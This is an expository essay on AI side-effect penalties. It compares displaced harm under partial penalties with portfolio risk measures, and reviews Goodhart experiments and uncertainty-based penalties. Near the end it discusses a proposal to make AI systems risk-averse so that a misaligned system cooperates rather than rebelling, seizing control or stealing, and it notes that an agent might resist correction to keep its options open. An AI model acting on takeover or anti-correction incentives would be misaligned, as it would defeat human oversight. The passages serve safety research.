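### Full protection and partial protection

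The same paper contains an argument for side-effect penalties. By Proposition 2, any rise in the proxy is an equal rise in utility if the agent must leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged and the proxy values the mentioned attributes as people do. In the recommender example, a system that must hold B, C and D at 5 can raise revenue only from 2 to 5. The proxy and utility each gain 3, which brings utility to its maximum of 20.

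Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore describe their results as a theoretical justification for avoiding impact. They add that it is hard to make an agent leave alone a large set of attributes that nobody has fully listed, and they expect this to remain hard. The proposition also requires complete protection, but a real penalty covers only the effects that have been measured.

Suppose the designers can measure engagement quality (B) and require the system to hold it at 5, but have no measure of diversity or well-being (C and D). A system that maximises revenue (A) now ends at A = 8.66, compared with A = 10 without the rule. Protecting B raises final utility from 10 to 13.66, but C and D end at 0 in both cases.

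A penalty gives the same result as the fixed rule. If the system loses λ for each unit by which B falls below 5, it lowers B to about 2.87 when λ is 0.3 and leaves B at 5 when λ is above about 0.58. C and D end at 0 whatever λ is, so their loss is residual harm. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the system that leaves B at 5 earns less revenue. An unpenalised system that stopped at a revenue of 8.66 could have left B, C and D at about 2.89 each. But a system that maximises revenue wouldn't stop there, so for that system the penalty neither causes nor prevents the loss of C and D.

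The result changes if the system has a limited task. Suppose advertisers have bought a fixed number of views, so the system needs revenue of 8 and gains nothing from more. Suppose also that it draws equally on the other three attributes when there is no penalty.

| | A | B | C | D | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 17 |
| No penalty | 8 | 3.46 | 3.46 | 3.46 | 18.39 |
| B held at 5 | 8 | 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 17.69 |

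Revenue is the same in the last two rows, so the comparison is fair. C and D are each about 1.12 lower when the system has to spare B, and this extra loss is the displaced harm. It outweighs the benefit, since B is 1.54 higher but C and D together are 2.24 lower. Even a very small penalty λ causes this, because the system can take everything from C and D instead of B without giving up any revenue.

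One possible solution is to protect more attributes. The next table compares a system that maximises revenue with one that needs revenue of only 7. The second system again lowers all unprotected attributes equally.

| Attributes held at 5 | Utility if the system maximises revenue | Utility if it needs revenue of 7 | Level of each unprotected attribute if it needs 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 19.37 | 4.12 |
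| B | 13.66 | 19.21 | 3.61 |
| B and C | 17.07 | 18 | 1 |
| B, C and D | 20 | Can't reach 7 | None left to lower |

Each added protection is an improvement for the system that maximises revenue, but for the one with the limited job it concentrates the damage on what remains, until full protection makes the job impossible. This matters for the design that Armstrong and Levinstein proposed, which caps the task reward. The cap prevents the worst losses, but it also leaves much unmeasured value intact, and a partial penalty can push harm onto it.

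The second result depends on what the system would have done without a penalty. Drawing equally on B, C and D happens to be the least harmful way to free up resources here, so any restriction makes things worse. Suppose instead that the system needs revenue of 8 and, without a penalty, would use up all of B first. C and D would then end at 4.24 each, and utility at 16.49. Holding B at 5 pushes C and D down to 2.35 each, which is more displaced harm than before. Utility still rises to 17.69, so a penalty can be worth having even when it displaces harm.

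### Substitutes and shared causes

In these examples, the system can substitute B, C and D for one another. Lowering diversity frees up attention for advertising just as lowering engagement quality does, so a system that can't do one does more of the other. A penalty on measured effects shifts harm to unmeasured ones when the system can substitute between them in this way.

Penalising a measured harm also reduces an unmeasured one when both have the same cause. Suppose clickbait damages both engagement quality and community well-being. A penalty on poor engagement then trains the system to show less clickbait, which improves well-being even though nobody measured it.

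One penalty can reduce one harm and increase another. In the system that needs revenue of 7, suppose B and D always move together. Without a penalty, B, C and D all end at 4.12. If the system must hold B at 5, D also stays at 5, and C has to supply everything the system needs, so it drops to 1. The penalty reduces the harm to well-being but greatly increases the harm to diversity.

Stated this way, the first two views are compatible. The first is right to the extent that serious harms share a cause with the loss of options that the penalty measures, and the second is right where an agent can do its job in several ways that damage different things. SafeLife looks more like the first case, because the AUP agent there sometimes did more of its task with less damage.

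Economists reached much the same condition while studying how to pay employees. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills that the test measured.

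In the model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which the school can test, and higher-order thinking, which it can't. Teachers enjoy some of their work and will do a certain amount of both without a bonus, but beyond that amount, more effort is unpleasant. The school pays α for each unit of measured performance. The teacher therefore puts effort into basic skills until α only just makes up for the unpleasantness of one more unit, and into higher-order thinking only until they stop enjoying it, because the school pays nothing for it.

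Now the school raises α and the teacher does one more unit of work on basic skills. Write c₁₂ for the amount by which this raises the cost of a further unit of work on higher-order thinking, and c₂₂ for the amount by which work on higher-order thinking raises its own further cost. To bring that cost back to zero, the teacher changes the effort spent on higher-order thinking by

−c₁₂ / c₂₂.

If the two kinds of teaching compete for the same energy, c₁₂ is positive and the untested one suffers. If preparing one makes the other easier, c₁₂ is negative and the untested one benefits. When test scores reflect effort without random error, the best rate of pay is

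α = v₁ − v₂ · c₁₂ / c₂₂,

where v₁ and v₂ are what one more unit of each kind of teaching is worth to the school.

Suppose basic skills and higher-order thinking are each worth 1. The best rate is 0.5 if each added unit of effort on basic skills takes half a unit away from higher-order thinking, and 1.5 if it adds half a unit. If it takes half a unit away and higher-order thinking is worth 3, the formula gives −0.5, so the school should charge teachers for good scores. But teachers could then lower the scores without effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that in such cases the best policy can be no incentive, even with a perfectly reliable test.

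They prove a stronger result for a builder who is renovating a house. The owner can measure punctuality but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without some of these unmeasured qualities. The builder can switch effort freely between them and punctuality. Any bonus for punctuality therefore draws all the effort into finishing on time, so the owner does best by paying a fixed fee. The recommender that needs revenue of 8 is a similar case. People are better off without the penalty on engagement quality (18.39) than with it (17.69), although the designers measure engagement quality perfectly and value it.

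The evidence in the 1991 paper is indirect. At the time, fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales revenue after royalties, while managers of very similar company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus for sales or profit. The paper's explanation is that a manager with a strong sales bonus would neglect the restaurant's long-term value, which is hard to measure and belongs to someone else. The comparison fits the model, but it is evidence about how firms write contracts and includes no observations of managers neglecting restaurants because of a bonus.

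The comparison between employees and trained agents also has a limit. In the model, teachers put some effort into unmeasured things because they like to, and a badly designed bonus wastes that goodwill. A reinforcement-learning agent has no goodwill towards diversity or well-being unless its training happens to produce something similar. A penalty can only push harm into parts of the world that the agent would otherwise have had no reason to disturb, so it displaces no harm if the agent would have wrecked everything anyway.

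### Weakening the assumptions

Theorem 2 makes the strong assumptions that optimisation goes on without limit, that every attribute trades off against the others, and that the proxy never changes. Displacement can happen without unlimited optimisation, as the recommender with a fixed revenue target shows. But the prediction that unmeasured attributes collapse depends on how far optimisation goes and how low those attributes can fall.

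In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth criticises the theorem because it guarantees a loss only if some floor is low enough, and real floors might not be. In his example, people value happiness and beauty equally, and the agent maximises happiness alone. If both start at 3, utility falls from 6 to about 4.25. If both start at 2, utility rises from 4 to about 4.25, because the agent reaches the floor for beauty before it has done much damage. The same can happen in the recommender, where maximising revenue from a poor start of (2, 2, 2, 2) raises utility from 8 to 10.

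Neth also objects that compactness rules out any utility function with a worst possible level. Surely a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. He proposes two simpler conditions:

- Minimal Balance: in the best possible state, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its floor. An agent that fully optimises the proxy then misses the best state.
- Actual Balance: some unmentioned attribute is above its floor today, and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. An agent that fully optimises the proxy then leaves people worse off than they were.

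The recommender satisfies Minimal Balance, since its best state is (5, 5, 5, 5). It doesn't satisfy Actual Balance, because if well-being is 0 and the other three attributes are about 5.77 each, utility is 17.32, slightly above the starting 17. Maximising revenue still lowers utility to 10. Actual Balance is therefore sufficient for a loss but not necessary. Neth adds that all these results concern the long run and don't show how soon losses begin.

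Experiments with limited optimisation give some idea of how often penalties start to push harm into unmeasured effects. They test a form of Goodhart's law, the principle, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For example, exam marks are a fair guide to knowledge until students have a strong enough reason to cheat.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, generated many small environments, including grids, trees and worlds with random transitions. For each one, they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two to make proxies of varying accuracy. They then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure, and in 19.3% of the experiments the true reward rose and then fell.

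This weakens two of the assumptions, since the agents faced limited pressure and the proxies weren't built by leaving attributes out. It also shows that a fall isn't inevitable, because about four in five experiments had none. That exact share is weak evidence about real systems, because it depends on how the researchers generated the rewards, and real designers don't choose theirs at random.

They explain this geometrically, treating each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Together, all the possible points form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction through that solid. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, moving straight along the proxy's direction increases both. Eventually the agent reaches a face and has to move along it, which may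 reduce the true reward. This risk grows with the angle between the two rewards.

Much the same happens in the recommender, although its boundary is curved. The directions of revenue and utility are 60 degrees apart. Revenue and utility both increase until A reaches 5, where the system meets the constraint. After that, increasing revenue reduces utility.

Karwowski and colleagues use this to decide when to stop training. The designer supplies an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. With the proxy scaled to length 1, training stops when a step would raise it by less than sin θ per unit of distance moved. In their experiments, this rule prevented the fall every time. But the rule is cautious by design, and it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

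The rule also requires an estimate of how wrong the proxy might be. In the recommender, the correct limit of 60 degrees stops the system when A is 5 and utility is 20. Designers who believed their proxy was off by at most 20 degrees would let it run until A was about 9.4 and utility had fallen to about 15.3, below its starting value. A designer who doesn't know what a penalty leaves out would struggle to set this limit.

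*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* changes a different assumption. In one of its models, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) give the agent an objective that increases with every attribute people value and differs from theirs only in how it trades one attribute against another. The paper also allows almost any set of possible states, as long as the attributes stay within limits, so it doesn't need a constraint that tightens with every attribute.

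The important states in this model are those where nothing can improve unless something else gets worse. Cross and colleagues prove that if any of these states is worth η or less to people, some objective of this kind will lead the agent to a state worth η or less. In their example, an agent runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some objective that increases with both still leads it to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

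If the recommender weights a unit of revenue ten times as heavily as a unit of anything else, it ends with A at about 9.85 and each of the other three at about 0.99. Utility is then 12.8, not much better than the 10 it would get by ignoring the other three. So a penalty that registers every side effect can still allow severe damage if it gives some of them far too little weight.

The theorem still requires some conflict between attributes. If one possible state were the best on every attribute, any objective that increased with all of them would select it. The model also still assumes unlimited optimisation. The theorem shows only that harmful objectives exist. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that it does not establish how likely training is to produce one, which would require assumptions about the objectives that training tends to favour. They take the results as a reason to limit how hard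 a system optimises, for example by having it choose at random from the better actions instead of always taking the best.

All of this work on proxies assumes that the objective stays fixed while the agent optimises it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that, under demanding conditions, people can avoid the losses in Theorem 2 by repeatedly revising the proxy. That result does not apply to a penalty that designers choose before training and never revise.

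## The case for treating side effects as risk in an investment portfolio

Investment managers also work with incomplete measures. They want a high return at limited risk, but they can limit only the risk they have estimated. The third view treats side effects the same way, as a risk to weigh against success at the task and never quite eliminate. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of side-effect penalties with portfolio methods, so this section compares the two sets of formulas directly.

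### Expected return and variance

The standard model comes from Markowitz's *Portfolio Selection* (1952). He rejected the rule that an investor should only maximise expected return. Under that rule, an investor would put everything into the asset with the highest expected return and would have no reason to diversify. Markowitz proposed that investors treat expected return as desirable and variance as undesirable.

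Let Xᵢ be the share of the money in asset i and μᵢ that asset's expected return. The portfolio's expected return is

E = Σ Xᵢ μᵢ,

and its variance is

V = Σ Σ Xᵢ Xⱼ σᵢⱼ.

Variance is the average squared distance between the return and its expected value. Its square root is the standard deviation, which investors call volatility. The covariance σᵢⱼ is the correlation between assets i and j multiplied by their two volatilities. When i and j are the same asset, the covariance is that asset's variance.

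The second formula shows why diversification reduces risk and why its benefit is limited. Markowitz remarks that sixty railway securities are less well diversified than a similar portfolio spread over railways, utilities, mining and manufacturing, because firms in the same industry tend to do badly at the same time. Suppose an investor divides money equally among sixty assets, each with a volatility of 20%. If their returns are uncorrelated, the portfolio's volatility is about 2.6%. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, it is about 14.3%, and adding more such assets would never bring it below 14.1%.

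A common way to combine the two quantities, which Daly, Maxwell and van Vuuren (2018), in *Feasible portfolios under tracking error, β, α and utility constraints*, use to compare portfolios, is

U = μ − θσ²,

where μ is the portfolio's expected return, σ² its variance and θ the investor's aversion to risk. This has the same form as the task reward minus λ times the measured change.

Markowitz wanted investors to choose a portfolio without first naming a value for θ. They would look at the efficient portfolios, which have the lowest variance for their expected return and the highest expected return for their variance, and then pick the combination of return and variance they liked best. A designer might hope to do the same by training agents with many values of λ and comparing the results, but this can miss good options.

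Suppose the way round the vase takes the parcel robot 9 steps. The short path then earns 6 and leaves two objects moved or broken, the way round earns 1 and leaves one, and standing still earns 0 and leaves none. All three are efficient in Markowitz's sense, and a designer might well choose the way round, but no value of λ makes the robot choose it. Tossing a coin between the short path and standing still would give an average reward of 3, more than the way round earns, with the same average of one object moved or broken. The robot must either break the vase or leave it whole, whereas investors can split their money between two portfolios, and the blend never has more than the average of the two variances. Every efficient portfolio is therefore the best one for some θ.

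### Tracking error

Most professional managers work against a benchmark, such as a stock index, that the client has chosen. Tracking error is the standard deviation of the difference between the portfolio's return and the benchmark's. (The economist Richard Roll, whose results appear below, used the term for the difference itself, as *tracking error ex ante versus ex post measures* points out.) If qᵢ is the benchmark's share of asset i, and xᵢ is how far the manager departs from that share, then

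(tracking error)² = Σ Σ xᵢ xⱼ σᵢⱼ.

Tracking error is the financial risk measure closest to a side-effect penalty, because both measure departure from a reference point. A manager who holds the benchmark has a tracking error of zero, just as an agent that does nothing has a penalty of zero under an inaction baseline. The post *low impact versus low side effects* describes the do-nothing world as a baseline that an AI can reach by not acting. It concludes that a measure using this baseline is a no-impact measure, and that designers need extra tricks to get useful work out of the agent. Clients have a similar complaint about managers who charge fees and only hold the index.

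Roll showed in 1992 that managers who seek a high return over the benchmark for a given tracking error almost never hold efficient portfolios. As Daly and colleagues summarise his results, some other portfolio nearly always has a higher expected return and lower volatility, though not a lower tracking error. The managers' portfolios also have a beta above 1, so they amplify the benchmark's rises and falls.

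A small example with made-up figures reproduces the effect. Assets A and C each have an expected return of 8% and a volatility of 20%, while B has an expected return of 4% and a volatility of 10%. The three are uncorrelated. The benchmark is half A and half B, and the client wants an expected return of 6.8%.

| Portfolio | Share of A / B / C | Expected return | Volatility | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
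| Benchmark | 50 / 50 / 0 | 6% | 11.2% | 0% |
| Lowest tracking error for 6.8% | 60 / 30 / 10 | 6.8% | 12.5% | 3.5% |
| Lowest volatility for 6.8% | 35 / 30 / 35 | 6.8% | 10.3% | 7.9% |

The last portfolio is better than the benchmark in both return and volatility. A manager who minimises tracking error avoids it, because it holds so much of C, which the benchmark doesn't contain. The total variance shows what the manager overlooks:

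portfolio variance = benchmark variance + 2 Σ Σ qᵢ xⱼ σᵢⱼ + (tracking error)².

In squared percentage points, the second portfolio's variance is 125 + 20 + 12 = 157. Only the 12 counts as tracking error. The 20 comes from buying more of A, which the benchmark already holds a lot of, so the manager's new bets lose money when the benchmark does. The third portfolio's variance is 125 − 80 + 62 = 107. Its departures from the benchmark are larger, but they offset some of the benchmark's risk.

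As before, whether the extra risk counts as displaced depends on what the manager would have done otherwise. Volatility is now 2.2 percentage points higher than if the manager had minimised it for the same return, but 1.8 points lower than if the manager had put 70% in A and 30% in B, which gives a 6.8% return with 14.3% volatility.

A side-effect penalty similarly does not apply to any harm that is already in the baseline. If a vase stands at the edge of a shelf, the robot incurs a penalty for moving it to safety but none for leaving it there. The penalised agent that left a person trapped in a water vat had the same incentive.

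Finance has remedies for this, but applying them to an agent requires information that a general penalty was supposed to do without. Jorion, in *Portfolio Optimization with Tracking-Error Constraints*, recommends also limiting the portfolio's total volatility. He finds that this can improve the portfolio substantially, and Daly and colleagues add that it reduces expected return only slightly. Chow, in *Portfolio Selection Based on Return, Risk, and Relative Performance*, subtracts both total variance and tracking error from the return. The equivalent for an agent would be to penalize both departures from the baseline and total harm, whatever its source. An investor can calculate total variance from the same estimates as tracking error, but calculating total harm requires first deciding what counts as harm.

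Adding more limits can also make them impossible to meet together. Daly and colleagues argue that a manager can't satisfy more than two of the usual constraints at once, and that a strict cap on likely losses is often incompatible with a tight limit on tracking error. Similarly, the recommender had too many constraints to reach its revenue target while protecting every other attribute.

### Value at risk and expected shortfall

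Variance treats a surprising gain and a surprising loss alike. Suppose one investment has a 10% chance of losing 9 and otherwise gains 1, while another has a 10% chance of gaining 9 and otherwise loses 1. Both have an expected return of 0 and a variance of 9, but few people would call them equally risky. Markowitz was aware of this limit and thought his rule more plausible for investing than for speculation, where people may care about the chance of an unusually large gain.

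Two other measures look only at losses. Let L be the loss and α a small probability such as 1%. Value at risk is

VaR_α = the smallest amount l for which P(L > l) ≤ α,

and expected shortfall, also called conditional value at risk or CVaR, averages the losses in the worst α of cases:

ES_α = (1/α) · ∫₀^α VaR_u du.

With α at 10%, the first investment has an expected shortfall of 9 and the second has one of 1.

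These measures suit side effects that are rare but serious. With λ at 3, the robot that scratched a wall on one trip in 250 had an average penalty of only 0.012 per trip, too little to justify even one extra step, which lowers its reward by 1. With value at risk at 1%, the penalty is zero, because scratches happen on only 0.4% of trips. With expected shortfall at 1%, scratches make up 40% of the worst 1% of trips, so the shortfall is 0.4. The penalty is then 1.2, so the robot will take one extra step to avoid scratching the wall.

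Expected shortfall is better than an average for effects that the designer has measured and the agent has encountered in training, but it can't include events too rare to have occurred there.

The financial measures require much the same three choices that Lindner and colleagues identified for side-effect penalties:

| Method | What it charges for | Reference point | Weight or limit | What it leaves out |
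|---|---|---|---|---|
| General side-effect penalty | Measured change in the state | Starting state, or the state after inaction | λ | Effects that the measure, baseline or time horizon misses |
| AUP | Changes in the agent's ability to pursue other goals | Its ability after doing nothing | λ | Harm to others that leaves the agent's abilities alone |
| Mean-variance | Spread of returns, in both directions | The portfolio's own expected return | θ | Risks missing from the estimates |
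| Tracking error | Spread of the difference from the benchmark | The benchmark's return | A limit, or a multiplier like θ | Risk the benchmark carries, and how the manager's bets add to it |
| Value at risk | The loss exceeded with probability α | Usually no loss | α and a limit | How large the losses beyond that point are |
| Expected shortfall | Average loss in the worst α of cases | Usually no loss | α and a limit | Losses outside the worst cases, and any missing from the data |

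### Where the likeness fails

Variance measures uncertainty, so it misses side effects that are certain to happen. A robot that breaks one vase on every trip has a variance of 0 in vases broken per trip, while a robot that breaks one on half its trips has a variance of 0.25. A penalty on variance would therefore favour the first robot, although it does twice the damage. Tracking error misses a constant shortfall in the same way, since a fund that falls exactly 2% short of its benchmark every year has a tracking error of zero.

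Variance misses a loss that is certain, but investors still account for it because it lowers the expected return, which is the other half of their objective. The robot's task reward doesn't include the vase, so damage that variance misses isn't counted at all. The designer therefore has to penalize the expected amount of damage as well as its spread, and a penalty on expected damage is an ordinary side-effect penalty.

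Diversification doesn't fully carry over to side effects either. An investor who splits money evenly among sixty uncorrelated assets, each with 20% volatility, cuts portfolio volatility to 2.6%, because gains on some assets partly offset losses on others. But a robot that scratches one wall in each of sixty rooms leaves sixty scratches, because doing well in one room doesn't repair the wall in another.

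Spreading harm does help when each further loss to the same thing is worse than the last. The recommender that needed revenue of 8 did the least damage when it drew equally on engagement, diversity and well-being, because under its constraint, taking everything from one of them did more damage in total. A forest may recover if loggers take a few trees from every part, but not if they clear one part entirely. This benefit depends on how each thing responds to damage, not on correlation as in finance, so a designer would have to know those responses to use it.

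The treatment of good surprises is a weaker objection, because side-effect penalties already differ in whether they penalize gains. AUP resembles variance in penalizing both gains and losses in what the agent can achieve, while relative reachability penalizes only losses, which makes it more like expected shortfall.

### A risk that the model leaves out

A two-asset portfolio, again with invented figures, is the simplest example of the second view's displaced harm. The assets are uncorrelated and have the same expected return. The investor's model estimates their volatilities at 20% and 10%, but the second asset's true volatility is 30%, perhaps because it is exposed to a kind of crash that hasn't happened yet.

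| Portfolio | Share of first / second asset | Measured volatility | True volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest measured variance | 20 / 80 | 8.9% | 24.3% |
| Equal shares | 50 / 50 | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Lowest true variance | 69 / 31 | 14.2% | 16.6% |

The investor who minimises measured variance puts four-fifths of the money into the more dangerous asset. Expected return is the same in every row, so this portfolio can be fairly compared with one split equally. Its true volatility is 6.3 points higher, and that increase is displaced risk for anyone who would otherwise have held equal shares. The result is the same for any θ above zero, because the investor gives up no return by shifting money between the assets. But an investor who would otherwise have put everything into the second asset, with a true volatility of 30%, is better off using the faulty model.

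MOSEK's *Benchmark relative portfolio optimization*, part of the documentation for a commercial optimiser, warns that if a factor appears in the forecast of returns but not in the risk model, the software treats it as a source of return without risk and weights the portfolio heavily towards it.

Random errors in risk estimates can also lead a manager to underestimate risk. *Second Order Risk* (Shepard, 2009) gives an example in which two assets both have a true volatility of 10%. A manager looks at past returns, estimates 8% for one and 11% for the other, and buys the first. Over many simulated repetitions, each with ten periods of returns, the chosen asset's estimated volatility averages 8.7%. The errors average out for a passive investor who always holds the same asset, but the active manager keeps choosing the asset with the lower estimate. Two people can therefore hold the same asset,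 see the same data and have good reason to forecast different risks, because one of them chose the asset for its low estimate.

The problem grows with the number of assets. If a manager estimates the covariances of N assets from T past returns and then optimises, Shepard shows that the forecast volatility should be multiplied by about

1 / (1 − N/T).

That doubles the forecast for 500 assets and four years of daily returns. He tested the correction on large US stocks over the ten years to April 2009. Optimised portfolios turned out riskier than their uncorrected forecasts, while random portfolios of the same stocks didn't, which suggests that optimisation was the cause. The corrected forecasts for the optimised portfolios were nearly as accurate as the forecasts for the random ones.

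The same reasoning applies to a measure of side effects. Even if its errors average zero over all the policies an agent might learn, training with a penalty favours policies with low measured change, including some whose effects the measure underestimates. The trained agent's measured impact will therefore tend to be too low. A designer who wants a fair figure should check the agent with a second measure not used in training.

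Shepard's correction works because N and T are known and the errors come from having too little data. It can't correct for the crash in the two-asset example, which doesn't appear in the data. Markowitz advised investors to use judgement for such omissions, by calculating tentative estimates and then adjusting them for "factors or nuances not taken into account by the formal computations". Even a rough adjustment can help. If the investor raises the second asset's estimated volatility from 10% to 20%, still well below the true figure, the lowest-variance portfolio holds equal shares of the two assets and its true volatility falls from 24.3% to 18.0%. But the investor has to suspect the right asset, just as the designer of a penalty has to think of rugs before increasing the weight on them.

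### Agents that avoid risk

Designers can also build risk aversion into the agent. An agent with a CVaR objective maximises the average reward in its worst episodes, such as the worst 10%, and so gives up some overall average reward to avoid very bad outcomes.

Whether this reduces side effects depends on whether the reward includes them. Suppose the parcel robot can take the short path, which always earns 6 and breaks the vase, or go through a lift lobby with nothing to break. The lobby usually takes 2 steps, for a reward of 8, but one time in ten it is crowded and takes 12 steps, for a reward of −2. The lobby's average reward is 7, so a robot that maximises average reward goes that way and leaves the vase intact. A robot that maximises its average reward over the worst 10% of episodes compares −2 with 6, so it takes the short path and breaks the vase every time. Subtracting 5 for a broken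 vase wouldn't change its choice, because the penalty would have to exceed 8.

*Bayesian Optimization of Risk Measures* (2020), which presents a method for making decisions by value at risk or CVaR, acknowledges a similar problem with risk-averse planning by people. Such planning might lead a hospital system to stockpile supplies before a pandemic, or a bank to hold enough cash to survive a crisis. But it might also lead the bank, whose measure of risk covers only its own losses, to demand higher credit scores, which could cut some groups off from loans they badly need.

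Caution can also apply to trade-offs between objectives rather than to chance. An agent that maximises the sum of several objectives can do very badly on one and make up for it on another. A strict maximin rule avoids this by maximising whichever objective is doing worst. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas have proposed a less strict rule, soft maximin, in which losses on one objective count for more than equal gains on another.

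One simple function of this kind is −Σ e^(−xᵢ), where xᵢ is the score on objective i. Suppose one plan scores 6 for deliveries and −2 for the condition of the office, and another scores 2 and 1. The first plan has the higher plain sum, 4 to 3. But the function gives about −7.4 for the first plan and −0.5 for the second, so the agent chooses the second, which leaves the office in better condition. Such an agent is less likely to sacrifice an objective completely than an agent that adds up its scores. But it can only protect objectives that somebody has listed and scored, which is the task that a general penalty was meant to avoid.

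### A penalty that follows from uncertainty

An agent that isn't averse to risk can still have a reason to limit side effects. Amodei and colleagues hinted at this in 2016 when they discussed uncertainty about the reward. They argued that the world is already fairly good by human standards, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, derive something like a penalty from this kind of uncertainty. In their setup, an assistant works for a person who knows the true reward function, but the assistant has only a probability for each function it might be. At every step, the person reveals the true function with probability p, and the assistant then pursues it as well as possible. They compare the assistant to a driver who has no passenger yet and waits where many likely trips would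 be quick to start.

The assistant simply maximises the expected total of the true reward. The paper proves that, until the person speaks up, it can do this by acting as if the reward in state s were

R̄(s) − (p / (1 − p)) · E[V(baseline) − V(s)]

and discounting later rewards by (1 − p)γ per step. Here R̄(s) is the average of the possible rewards in that state, and V is the best total reward available from a state under one of the possible functions. The expectation averages over those functions. The baseline is the state the assistant would be in if it had done nothing from the beginning, averaged over chance events.

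So p / (1 − p) takes the place of λ. The sooner the assistant expects to learn what people really want, the more reward it should give up to keep its options open. Suppose that γ is 0.99 and breaking a vase gains 2 in average reward immediately but lowers V by 10 from then on.

| Expected wait for the true reward | Expected loss from breaking the vase | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 9.1 | Spares it |
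| 100 steps | 5.0 | Spares it |
| 1,000 steps | 0.9 | Breaks it |

The assistant changes its choice at a wait of about 400 steps. Variance does not affect when it switches. A certain drop of 10 in V counts as much as an even chance of a drop of 20, although a risk-averse investor would consider the even chance worse. Certain harm, which variance does not measure, also counts in full.

The result supports the first view's claim that preserving options can serve goals nobody has specified. It doesn't justify existing penalties as they stand, and Turner and colleagues say that they haven't derived any of them as a solution to the problem. In their formula, the assistant's actions can't change V(baseline), so deleting that term wouldn't change its behaviour. The formula therefore doesn't help researchers choose between the baselines they have argued about. It also rewards the assistant for increasing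 its options, whereas AUP penalises increases. They warn that increasing options could be dangerous, since an agent might keep its options open by preventing people from correcting it. Their model excludes that possibility by assuming that the person can always reveal the true reward.

Turner and colleagues also tested AUP against a standard drawn from their theory. They let an agent act for ten steps, gave it a new reward function, and added up what it had earned and what it could still earn. In a grid world where the agent could wedge a crate in a corner, AUP beat an unpenalised agent on 780 of 1,000 random reward functions. In another, where the agent could bump into a person, AUP won on only 493, and they don't know why the two worlds differ. In both worlds, AUP did far better when the new function penalised the side effect and only slightly worse when it rewarded it.

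A variant of AUP without the absolute value, which penalises gains in ability and rewards losses, produced the same behaviour, so these two worlds are a poor test of whether losing options is what matters. We can also learn little about human goals from the random reward functions. As the paper acknowledges, a realistic probability distribution over human goals is hard to specify, and the assistant won't protect anything that has no value under any function it considers possible.

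### Risk aversion over resources

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a more recent proposal from the research organisation Forethought, uses risk aversion for a different purpose. It recommends training AI systems to be risk-averse about their own money, computing power and other resources, so that a system with the wrong goals has a reason to cooperate with people instead of trying to seize control.

The suggested utility function for wealth w is

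u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where α sets the degree of risk aversion and has nothing to do with the probability in value at risk. With w in dollars and α at 0.01, the system prefers a certain $40, worth about 0.33, to an even chance of $100, worth about 0.32. Utility can never exceed 1, so even control of the universe is worth little more than a few hundred dollars. Suppose the system thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and a promise of payment has a 51% chance of being kept. It then prefers to cooperate for an offer of about $394. If it is nearly certain that a rebellion would succeed, no payment is enough.

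The proposal is no substitute for a side-effect penalty, because the system's wealth is the same whether a vase is whole or broken. Unless someone pays it to be careful, it has no reason to walk round the vase. Forethought presents the proposal as one line of defence among several and suggests that developers begin by measuring how risk-averse their systems already are. In early results, *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that most of the language models it tested were almost always close to risk-neutral in a set of realistic decisions. Claude Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of the decisions, most of all in one about an AI's autonomy and influence. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly risk-averse only when the decision concerned an investment portfolio.

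Too much risk aversion can also replace one kind of misconduct with another. Forethought considers a system that can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. With α at 0.01, cooperation is worth about 0.50 and theft about 0.09, so the system cooperates. If α were 1, either sum would be worth almost 1, and only the probabilities would matter. The system would then steal the $10, though it would still avoid a risky rebellion.

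## Do measured and unmeasured harm fall together? Experiments with agents

To show how a penalty affects unmeasured harm, an experiment has to include an unpenalised agent that does about as much work as the penalised one, and record some harm that the penalty misses or measures wrongly. The experiments below vary widely in how well they meet these conditions.

### A vase to rescue and a dish to leave alone

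In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues used two small grid worlds with a conveyor belt that moves one square after each of the agent's actions. In one world, the belt carries a vase that breaks if it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and each episode lasts 20 steps, which leaves time to act after the vase is off. In the other world, the belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, which it can do equally fast whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt on the way.

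Krakovna (2018, *AI Safety*), in an article about this work, explains that the belt worlds are meant to expose bad incentives that a penalty introduces, so an agent without a penalty should behave correctly. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is the bad one, that agent mostly did, scoring 0.98 with the vase and 0.8 with the sushi, where it had no reason to move the dish or leave it. A score near 0 must therefore come from the penalty.

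| Baseline | The vase | The sushi |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Rescued, with every deviation measure | Taken off the belt, with relative reachability and AUP's measure |
| Inaction | Rescued and then put back, with most measures | Left alone, with every measure |
| Stepwise inaction | Rescued, with every measure | Left alone, with every measure |

The sushi results follow the same pattern as the example of the colleague's sandwich. When the baseline is the starting state, relative reachability penalizes the agent once the customer has eaten the dish, because states with an uneaten dish can no longer be reached. The agent therefore takes the dish away before the customer can eat it. It has no reason to do this under either inaction baseline.

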